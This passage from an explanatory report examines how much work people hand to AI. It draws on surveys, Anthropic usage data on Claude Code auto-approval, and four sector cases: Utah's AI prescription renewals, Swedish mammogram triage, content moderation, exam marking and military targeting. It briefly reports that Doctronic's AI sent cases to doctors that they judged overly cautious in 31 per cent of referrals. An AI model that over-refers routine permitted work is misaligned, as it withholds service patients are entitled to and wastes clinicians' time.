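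Workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was weak, at −0.28. The correlation between fear of losing the job and desire for automation was −0.22. Enjoyment seemed to matter more in some fields than in others. In arts, design and media, workers' average rating favoured automation for only 17.1 per cent of tasks. One worker in that field welcomed help with tedious steps but added, "No content creation."

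Shao and colleagues also asked how much a person should be involved, using what they call the Human Agency Scale:

- **H1:** the AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** the AI needs minimal human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** the AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
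- **H5:** the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Fifty-two AI experts also rated the tasks. For 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9 per cent, and workers chose a lower level on the remaining quarter.

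Shao and colleagues interpret the gap as a preference for more human involvement than the technology requires. But they asked workers how much collaboration the task would need to be done effectively. A worker who answered "essential" may have wanted to stay involved, or may have expected the AI to do the job badly. So some of the gap is probably a disagreement about what AI can do. The workers knew the tasks better and the experts knew the AI better, so it isn't obvious who was right. The experts' ratings are also from early 2025, and many would be lower now.

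### Approving the work and deciding the outcome

Choudhuri and colleagues asked 448 Microsoft developers to describe, in their own words, where they wanted AI and where they didn't. This separated objections to AI producing the work from objections to AI deciding the outcome, which a single measure of how much people would delegate can't do. Three language models from different companies then rated 1,535 answers on the five-level scale of automation. On a sample, their ratings agreed closely with those of two researchers.

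In 74 per cent of the answers, the developer accepted at most the consensual level, at which a person must approve the AI's work. Another 10 per cent accepted the monitored level, at which a person keeps only a veto, and 16 per cent accepted full automation. Most of the developers willing to give up approval would therefore give up the veto too, although some may not have mentioned a safeguard they took for granted.

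The researchers then tested which features of a task were associated with letting the AI cross the action boundary, where it starts to produce the work, and the decision boundary, where approval becomes optional. The table gives the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in a developer's rating of each feature. A ratio below 1 means developers were less likely to let the AI cross the boundary when they rated the task higher on that feature. Brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

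| Feature of the task | Action boundary | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for the outcome | **0.82** (0.70 to 0.98) | 0.91 (0.76 to 1.09) |
| Task identity | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.07) | **0.78** (0.64 to 0.95) |
| Mental effort (task demand) | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) | **1.20** (1.05 to 1.42) |
| Value to the project and the developer | 0.95 (0.79 to 1.13) | 1.05 (0.87 to 1.27) |

These effects are modest. If a developer had a 26 per cent chance of letting the AI decide, a ratio of 0.78 would lower it to about 22 per cent, and a ratio of 1.20 would raise it to about 30 per cent.

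Developers who felt accountable for a task were more reluctant to let the AI produce the work, even subject to their approval. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Task identity, meaning how far a developer enjoys a task and sees it as part of who they are, was most clearly linked to wanting to keep the final judgment. Developers who identified with a task often still let the AI draft it.

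This is slightly surprising, because the story-writing experiment suggested that people lose much of their satisfaction as soon as the AI produces the work. The estimate for task identity at the action boundary points in that direction, but it is too uncertain to count as a finding. The contrast between the two boundaries is weaker than it first appears, because the intervals for accountability overlap a great deal, as do those for task identity. Each feature may therefore have much the same effect at both boundaries.

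The result for demand is more worrying. Developers were readier to let the AI decide when a task took more mental effort. One loved coding but said there was "simply too much work to do". A company could therefore get its staff to let the AI decide just by giving them more to do, even if nobody had judged that the AI was ready. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that staff under pressure will hand over both repetitive chores and the difficult work that teaches them to judge what an AI produces.

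The kind of work mattered more than any of these four ratings. Compared with coding, the odds of accepting a higher level of automation were about a third as large for work such as mentoring and communication, 0.42 times as large for design and planning, and 1.67 times as large for testing, security and code review. Developers explained that design mistakes are hard to reverse and that a test is already a check on something else. They seem to have considered the stakes here, even though the value of a task had no detectable effect.

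The kind of work, the developers' experience and attitudes, and the other measured features explained about 7 per cent of the variation in the level of automation developers accepted. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49 per cent. Any single level a company sets for a task will therefore suit some of its developers badly.

### Trust and fulfilment in everyday tasks

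Outside work, people can usually choose how much of a task to hand over. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from booking a trip to coping with emotional distress. Each person rated one scenario from each area for how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if it could do the whole task.

Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Overall, 16 per cent of the answers were "none" and 15 per cent were "the entire amount".

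The researchers then estimated the effect of each consideration while holding the others constant. People wanted 0.473 points more automation for each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, and 0.077 points less for each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Moving from the lowest rating to the highest therefore corresponds to about 1.9 points more automation for trust and 0.3 points less for worry about lost fulfilment. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected it to save them money.

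The task's effect on the well-being of people they cared about made no clear difference (estimate −0.019). Its effect on their own long-term well-being or identity made no clear difference either, and neither did concerns about privacy.

Most respondents also described how they wanted the AI to do the task. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps control of important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. In 48 per cent of the usable descriptions, people wanted the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or override. Nobody asked respondents directly whether they wanted such a right, so others may have assumed they would have it. Still, the evidence that people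 want the AI to do much of the work is stronger than the evidence that they want to approve it.

### How stakes can disappear from the results

Consequences for others had no detectable effect, which seems odd if high stakes are a reason to keep people involved. This may be partly because stakes affect trust. People who are asked whether they trust an AI with a task are likely to think about what would happen if it failed.

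For Lubars and Tan's medical examples, respondents rated their trust in the AI's ability from 1 to 5 and their preferred level of delegation from 1 to 4.

| Task | Trust: flu | Trust: cancer | Delegation: flu | Delegation: cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Planning treatment | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Explaining it to the patient | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Trust and delegation are both lower for cancer. A model that holds trust constant compares tasks with which people trust the AI equally, so it removes any effect that stakes have by lowering trust. Suppose that one extra point of stakes lowers trust by e points, that one extra point of trust raises delegation by b points, and that stakes also change delegation directly by c points. The total effect of one extra point of stakes is then:

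c − b·e

In Wheeler and colleagues' model, b is 0.473. If c were zero and e were 0.5 (an invented figure), each one-point increase in stakes would lower delegation by about 0.24 points. The model would still show no independent effect of stakes, because c is the only effect of stakes it includes.

The model also adjusts for the area of life and the scenario within it, so it mostly compares people who rated the same task differently. This leaves out the contrast between tasks such as finding a recipe and interpreting symptoms, where the stakes differ most. The wording of the question is also a problem, because a task can affect people's well-being a great deal even when an AI's mistake would do little harm, as when it suggests a dull recipe to someone cooking for a family.

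These explanations don't fully account for the earlier survey, because Lubars and Tan found only a weak correlation between risk and delegation even without holding trust constant. High stakes may give people reasons both to delegate and not to. Someone with a complicated tax return has a lot to lose from an AI's mistake, but also from their own, and might delegate the return because it matters. If people do give too little weight to stakes, that is no reason for a hospital to do the same, since a wrong dose harms the patient however people feel about delegation.

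All four surveys measured trust, risk or enjoyment at about the same time as the preferences they were meant to explain, so they can't show what caused what. People may delegate because they trust the AI, or trust it because they delegated before and nothing went wrong. Enthusiasm for AI in general could also raise both trust and willingness to delegate. Researchers could run an experiment in which they show a random half of the participants the AI's true error rate, then compare how much each half delegates.

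The surveys also don't show whether people's trust is deserved. In Shao and colleagues' data, workers' desire to automate a task correlated at only 0.17 with experts' ratings of AI's ability to do it. A firm that automated the tasks its staff most wanted to hand over would often pick ones that AI did badly.

### What users let a coding agent do

Records of use avoid some of these problems because they show people using a real agent for real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from software that other businesses built on its Claude models.

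By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action. Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 per cent. Auto-approval moves the user from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed ("on the loop").

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and next stopping. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, users move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it starts and has less need to interrupt.

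But interruptions don't measure how many errors people catch. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more guidance. The records don't show how many errors got through while nobody was watching.

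In the data from other businesses' software, only 0.8 per cent of almost a million actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. Most actions could therefore be checked afterwards. But an agent takes many actions in one job. If the irreversible ones were spread evenly, a job with 100 actions would have about a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. Requiring approval for only these actions would stop the agent about once every 125 actions, which is worth it to catch mistakes that nobody can undo.

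People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Complexity isn't the same as stakes, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the rule that people should stay involved in important work. A one-line edit could stop a bank's payments, while a hobbyist's compiler may harm nobody. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks have too many steps for people to approve each one, and that experienced users, who give the AI more independence, may bring more of the complex tasks.

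Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's privacy rules kept the company from checking them against the underlying conversations. In a separate check, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of human involvement are probably lower. But the data don't show whether somebody reviewed the work later.

That later review helps to reconcile the records with what developers told Choudhuri and colleagues. A developer who insists on approving AI-written code can still let an agent run every command on auto-approval, then read the finished code before adding it to a product. The commands are then at the monitored level, while the code is at the consensual level.

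### The same task in a different product

How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. For the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, its regular report on the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude rate how much it decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic then compared the ratings for Claude Code with those for its chat and office products.

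Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in the chat and office products for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more for the same kind of output, and the rest from differences in what they asked for. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

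A better model doesn't explain the whole difference. Among conversations that used the mid-range model Sonnet, Claude still had 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code. This supports the idea that autonomy depends on the product's design as well as the model's capability. But people choose which product to open, and someone who wants to hand over a whole article may choose Claude Code for that reason. To measure the effect of the product alone, Anthropic would have to assign people to products at random.

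Earlier editions of the index counted how often people used Claude for automation or augmentation, but they defined both by the style of the conversation. A conversation counts as automation if the user gives Claude a task with little further input, or mainly passes back feedback on the result. It counts as augmentation if the user learns from Claude, develops the work with it or asks it to check something. Someone who asks for an email and reads it before sending it still decides what gets sent, but the index counts this as automation.

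By this measure, the automated share of use on Claude.ai, the consumer website, rose from 41 per cent in January 2025 to a peak in August, when automation was more common than augmentation, then fell to 45 per cent in November (Anthropic, 2026). In Anthropic's September 2025 report, automation made up 77 per cent of use by businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software, compared with about 50 per cent on Claude.ai. This gap partly reflects how the businesses set up their software. For example, a program that sorts invoices overnight has nobody at the keyboard to develop the work with Claude.

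Experience had a different effect on Claude.ai than in Claude Code. According to the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), people who had joined Claude.ai at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work step by step with Claude, and much less likely to leave it to finish a task alone. Their conversations were also more successful, even after Anthropic adjusted for differences in their requests. Experience therefore doesn't always lead people to delegate more. Claude.ai users may learn that another round improves the answer, while Claude Code users may learn that most of their approvals change nothing.

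### Defaults, habit and volume

A default setting can determine the level of automation for people who never think about it. Claude Code's original default required approval for each action, so some new users may have kept approving actions only because that was the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a switch on several subscription plans to a mode in which the agent can work for longer without asking. Users on those plans who never open the settings now start with more automation, although their preferences may be the same.

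Anthropic argues that manual approval had become a habit, because users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests. That figure alone doesn't show that they were careless. If 1 per cent of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. A user who refused 3 per cent at random would approve almost as many, but would let nearly every harmful action through. Planting harmful requests, like the errors planted in the pharmacist's queue, would show whether users were checking.

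Anthropic also says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. If so, the new default could make users safer as well as save them time. That would fit the evidence that people who approve a long series of mostly correct outputs catch few errors. But Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people run it for longer. An independent test would be useful, especially for non-coding work, where mistakes are often harder to detect and undo.

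A high volume of AI output can also make people give up approving it when they would rather continue. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled.

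Employees have responded by building tools that show them what the agents are doing and by monitoring the flow of work. This is sensible, but it means they have moved from the consensual level to the monitored one for much of the output. A survey question about a single task would not have predicted this change, because a person who can easily approve one report may be unable to approve 50. A company that wants people to approve an agent's work therefore has to limit how much the agent produces or pay more people to read it.

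### Whose choices the records show

Some tasks that people want to hand over hardly appear in records of AI use. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation in Shao and colleagues' survey accounted for only 1.26 per cent of Claude.ai use around the start of 2025. Some of these occupations may employ few people, which would partly explain the low share. Workers may also have lacked permission to use AI, or a product that suited their job. On average, the researchers found no more start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator working on tasks that workers wanted to automate than on tasks they didn't.

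These records all come from one company's customers, and programmers are heavily overrepresented among them. Programmers can test code by running it, which makes it safer to let an agent work unsupervised. Anthropic itself notes that people may be slower to trust agents in law, medicine or finance, because results there take much more effort to check.

The June edition of the Economic Index also includes a survey in which Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for some form of collaboration in which people's work still mattered or new kinds of job appeared. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Many people expressed both hopes, which are close to the usual rule for choosing what to automate.

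Users who delegated more were also more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and sense of meaning over the next year. This seems to conflict with the accounts of engineers who felt they had lost the best part of their work, but people who are enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more and expect more from it. Anthropic found much the same pattern after allowing for how long people had used Claude, although length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. The engineers were also describing a change that had already happened, while the survey asked about the year ahead.

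Only 12 per cent of the respondents were women. Among people in similar occupations, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. A more balanced group of users might therefore delegate less than the users in these records. The survey also excluded anyone with fewer than five recorded sessions over a few weeks, so it provides little evidence about people who tried Claude and decided to keep doing the work themselves.

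## How the features settle the level in four sectors

Programmers can test and undo most of what a coding agent does, and they usually live with the result themselves. When an AI renews a prescription, removes a post, marks an exam or proposes a military target, its mistakes harm somebody else. All four kinds of work involve large numbers of similar cases, which favours automation, but they differ in how bad an error is, whether anyone can undo it, and what the person in charge can see before deciding.

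### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Renewing a prescription for a long-term medicine is among the most repetitive tasks a doctor does, and few doctors would miss it. The harm from an error depends on the drug. A patient who wrongly gets another month of allergy tablets will probably be fine, but the wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed.

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI for a year to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks a prescription database in case a doctor has since changed the dose. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent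 tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends the order to a pharmacy. Otherwise a doctor takes over. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The level of automation rises in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they review 5 to 10 per cent each month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since tightened the first phase by requiring 250 approved prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move on. This makes sense because 250 safe renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence that migraine drugs will be renewed safely.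 But even 250 renewals without an error would not rule out an error rate of about 1.2 per cent. The state also took two drugs off the list, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause a dangerous one.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when every renewal still needed a doctor's approval. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other cases, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the request. At least one doctor supported 97 per cent of the AI's renewal recommendations. At these rates, the AI would recommend renewing 720 out of 1,000 requests, and neither doctor would support about 22 of those renewals.

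The 97 per cent figure is biased in the system's favour, because a second opinion on the disputed cases could only raise the rate of agreement. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might never hear of it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that an outside evaluation has begun. Planting faulty requests would be a better test than measuring agreement, since two doctors who skim the same notes will also agree.

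The AI sent the remaining 28 per cent of cases to doctors, who considered 31 per cent of these referrals overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more cases. That would save doctors' time, but an unnecessary referral takes a few minutes, whereas a wrong renewal could put someone in hospital.

About three months into the programme, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Using a published framework, Doctronic itself rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, and the state didn't yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. Because a doctor approved every renewal, the absence of incidents is weak evidence about how the AI would perform alone.

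#### Who answers for a renewal

Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later phases, when that doctor may never have seen the case. This could make the doctor a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision that software made. Utah reduces that risk by promising in the agreement not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. But the name then means less to the patient than it appears to. In its answers to the public, the state describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the promise.

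Compensation is clearer, because patients keep their right to sue and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside its own money. The system also logs each step of its decisions, so someone can later find out why it renewed a drug.

#### Is a renewal paperwork or medicine?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a doctor must reassess the patient at every refill, because patients might otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for years. It asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, but this answers the objection only for the first phase. The American College of Physicians (2026) called for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

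Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, AI renewals that always include questions about side effects may be more careful than the process they replace, even if they're less careful than a good appointment. One advantage of a doctor who knows the patient is access to the medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the programme should require such access.

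Utah has since gone beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. A doctor approves them for the first 100 patients, checks them daily after the fact for the next 500, and later checks a weekly sample. The AI makes a larger decision than in a renewal, because no doctor has chosen the treatment. But it can prescribe only creams and similar skin treatments, only to adults, and not for severe acne, so a mistake would do less harm than with many of the drugs on Doctronic's list. Utah's stated policy is to demand more evidence when an error would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is a better guide than whether a prescription is new.

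Utah can waive only its own rules, as the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology, and it's unclear whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Reading mammograms in Sweden

Reading screening mammograms is just as repetitive, but a mistake on any image can be serious. A radiologist looks at well over a hundred normal images for each cancer, and a missed cancer may grow for two years before the next appointment. For this reason, Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram.

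A Swedish trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and still decided which women to call back for more tests.

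The AI therefore worked at two levels. It only helped the radiologist make the diagnosis, but it decided by itself whether a second person would look at the image.

| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | about 61,000 | about 110,000 |

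Interim results had already shown the 44 per cent cut in readings, and Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Cancers that appear between screenings matter most, because they include those that radiologists missed and those that grow fast. Their rate was 12 per cent lower with AI. This difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new method was no worse, and it did. False alarms did not increase.

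The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group over the whole period, although the two groups were almost the same size. Some of these were probably cancers that the other group's next screening would find, and finding them sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and finding those leads to needless treatment.

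Different conditions may explain why the result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in that experiment were wrong by design. The Swedish trial used a good AI, every radiologist could examine the image itself, and the second reader concentrated on a group where cancer was more common. All of these should help people catch errors. The trial didn't test whether the AI could clear low-risk mammograms with no radiologist at all, so it supports halving the human work on most images but not removing it.

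The two medical programmes suggest that repetition is a reason to use AI, and that the harm from an error should determine how much evidence to require before removing a person. Sweden removed one of two readers after a randomised trial with over 100,000 women. After a few hundred cases per group of drugs, Utah plans to remove the only doctor who approves a prescription renewal in advance. A few hundred cases may be enough for allergy tablets, but they are thin evidence for blood thinners.

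### Moderating posts and videos

Content moderators check whether posts break a platform's rules or the law. The work is repetitive and can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators that viewing violent and abusive material had damaged their mental health. In 2024 a Kenyan court case revealed that doctors had diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. This harm is part of the cost of each human review in the review inequality, so it's a reason to automate even when people are more accurate.

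If a platform wrongly removes a post, it silences someone, and if it leaves up a threat or a video of abuse, someone else suffers. Both errors can be serious, but restoring a post is easier than undoing the effects of a video that millions have watched.

There are too many uploads for people to approve each one. TikTok reported removing about 190 million videos in the second quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.7 per cent of uploads. That implies about 27 billion uploads in three months. Even at ten seconds each, checking them all would take more than 150,000 people working full time.

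Platforms instead divide the work by how certain the software's classification is and how severe the violation would be. Software removes clear violations and copies of known illegal images on its own. People review doubtful cases, and users can appeal. Automation accounted for about 164 million, or 86 per cent, of the videos TikTok removed that quarter. TikTok later reinstated about 7.5 million videos, equal to 4 per cent of all removals. The share of wrongful removals is probably higher, since many people don't bother to appeal.

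When a platform requires more confidence before removing posts, it wrongs fewer of the people who post but exposes viewers to more harmful content. In January 2025 Meta said that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. It restricted automatic detection mainly to illegal material and severe violations, waited for user reports about lesser ones, and required more confidence before taking posts down. By Meta's count, mistaken removals in the United States then fell by about half within a quarter. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views on Facebook to about 0.09 per cent.

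The EU's Digital Services Act sets a minimum level for one step, the handling of complaints. A platform may remove a post automatically, but it can't decide a complaint about the removal solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise those decisions. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Like the British rule for automated decisions, this requirement protects only people who complain.

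The person reviewing an appeal also needs more than the post. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and the company reported him and closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. A moderator who saw only the photographs couldn't have known about the appointment. When an error can ruin someone's reputation and erase years of their email, the reviewer has to hear the user's explanation and be allowed to act on it.

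### Marking exams and mentoring students

Marking is tedious, and many teachers would happily give it up. Most errors lose a student only a point or two, and the student can ask for the work to be checked. An error that turns a pass into a fail is more serious. The EU's AI Act generally classes software that evaluates students as high-risk, so people will have to oversee it once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

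Overseeing AI grading may be no less tedious than grading. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 computer science students and psychology researchers with grading experience to check the marks an AI had given to 82 exam answers on paper. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The team told them that university rules required a person to check the AI's marks and identify possible errors, and let them decide how.

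Most graders began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They couldn't finish, and they found it frustrating because they were doing the old job plus an extra step. Several felt bored, tired or useless. They also disagreed about what they were responsible for. One insisted that "somebody should be responsible for the grade" and that it couldn't be the AI, while another felt safer because the AI shared the responsibility.

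Participants suggested checking only some of the answers, such as those with no points or full points, or those where the AI might have wrongly failed a student. One participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away, while another found it more meaningful to look for students whom the AI had treated too harshly. When participants later designed their own screens, two groups left out the button for accepting each mark, so that the overseer would step in only to change a mark.

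Without that button, the overseer can veto marks but no longer approves each one, which crosses the decision boundary. That's probably right for most answers, because an error does little harm and a student can appeal. But students who received too many points won't complain, just as the shop's customers keep quiet about overpayments, so the university would still need to check a random sample of marks.

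The study was small and didn't measure how many of the AI's errors people caught. None of the participants had used AI for grading before, and practice might have cleared up some of their confusion. Still, they were confused mainly because they were told to oversee the AI but not what oversight involved. A university could avoid much of this confusion by telling the overseer to read every fail and near-fail and check 5 per cent of the rest, and by letting them change any mark without asking permission. It should also name the lecturer who answers for the final grades.

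Even dull work like marking can have enjoyable parts. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny answers with other tutors, and several participants wanted to add encouraging comments or useful feedback for students. An automated system that wrote the comments as well as assigning the points would remove some of what made marking bearable.

Mentoring differs on almost every feature. Each student's situation is different, and it can take years to find out that advice was bad. Nobody can calculate an error rate when people disagree about what good advice would have been. Many teachers chose the job partly for this contact with students, and a student may value the attention of someone who knows them. The developers in the Microsoft survey were much less willing to automate mentoring than coding.

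University staff seem to draw a similar line. Anthropic's 2025 analysis of how educators use Claude classified about half of the conversations on student records and evaluation as automation, compared with about a third of those on advising and mentoring. A sensible level for mentoring is decision support at most. The AI might collect a student's marks and list the courses still open to them, while the teacher handles the conversation.

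### Choosing military targets

Choosing targets involves repetitive work, such as comparing thousands of images and reports, but an error can kill people and nobody can reverse it. Commanders answer for the decision under the law of war, and whether anyone enjoys the work shouldn't count.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can also mean deciding when, where and against what kind of target to use a weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt,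 such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, because a person couldn't react fast enough.

Software that recommends targets isn't an autonomous weapon under this definition, because a person still selects each one. It therefore doesn't need the extra approvals. Formally, it has a lower level of automation.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested how much that means in practice. Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

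The cause is less certain. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covered press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

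These statements could all be true. If an old record still listed a building as a military site, software could process the record correctly and a person could approve the strike in good faith. This kind of error is older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers relied on outdated maps. So no one can conclude that AI caused the deaths in the Minab strike, at least until the investigators publish their findings.

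The case does show why "a human decides" is an incomplete answer. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people shared the work, and staff may have prepared some targets weeks earlier, so nobody outside the military knows how long anyone spent on each. But proposing targets faster puts pressure on whoever has to verify them. Even a conscientious officer can't detect the mistake if they see only a summary drawn from the same outdated record. They would need a recent image or a report from another source, time to look at it, and the authority to delay the strike.

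### Setting a level for each step

In each of these sectors, a single level for the whole task would hide the important choice. "Doctors oversee the renewals" is true in every phase of Utah's programme, and "a person approves the strike" could describe a careful or a careless process. With the steps listed, one can ask how often the AI gets each one wrong, how bad the error is, and whether anyone later in the process could notice it.

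The people who make the final decision differ in how much of the original evidence they see. Swedish radiologists look at the original image, so they can find a cancer even if the AI gave it a low score. Utah's doctors mostly see the answers that the AI collected. An officer may see a target file that is several steps removed from its sources. The further people are from the original evidence, the more easily a mistake in the early, dull steps can get past their final approval. Gathering information therefore needs its own check when every later step depends on it, even though it looks like the safest step to automate. Doctronic's system, for example, compares the patient's label with a separate database. A targeting system could similarly block any target without a recent image, and commanders could limit the number of targets to what their staff can verify.

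The level of automation can also differ between cases and change over time. In Sweden, AI assigned a second reader according to risk, and platforms send doubtful posts to human reviewers. Utah allows more automation as evidence accumulates, but its rules for newer treatment programmes, such as the one for acne, return every case to a doctor after a severe incident. Like the American insurance laws, Utah's renewal programme lets software approve requests but leaves refusals to a doctor. However, wrongly approving a drug harms the patient rather than an insurer, so approvals need checking too.

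Splitting a task can lose information at each handover, and a person who handles only one step may not notice that the whole process is failing. This is another reason to put one person in charge of all of it.

| Task | Repetitive? | Harm of an error | Who answers | Do people value doing it? | Level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing prescriptions (Utah) | Very | Slight to fatal, depending on the drug | The company, with a named doctor | Rarely | A doctor approves each renewal at first, then reviews them afterwards | Doctors agreed with 91% of recommended renewals; no serious incidents reported early on |
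| Reading mammograms (Sweden) | Very | A cancer found late | Radiologists and their clinic | Some do | AI chooses one or two readers; radiologists decide | 80.5% of cancers found at screening, against 73.8%; 44% fewer readings |
| Moderating posts | Extremely | Lost speech or exposure to harm | The platform | Rarely, and it can injure them | Automatic for clear cases, people for doubtful ones and appeals | TikTok reinstated videos equal to 4% of removals |
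| Marking exams | Very | Usually a few points, sometimes a fail | Unclear to the overseers | Parts of it | AI marks; a person checks | Overseers marked everything again and ran out of time |
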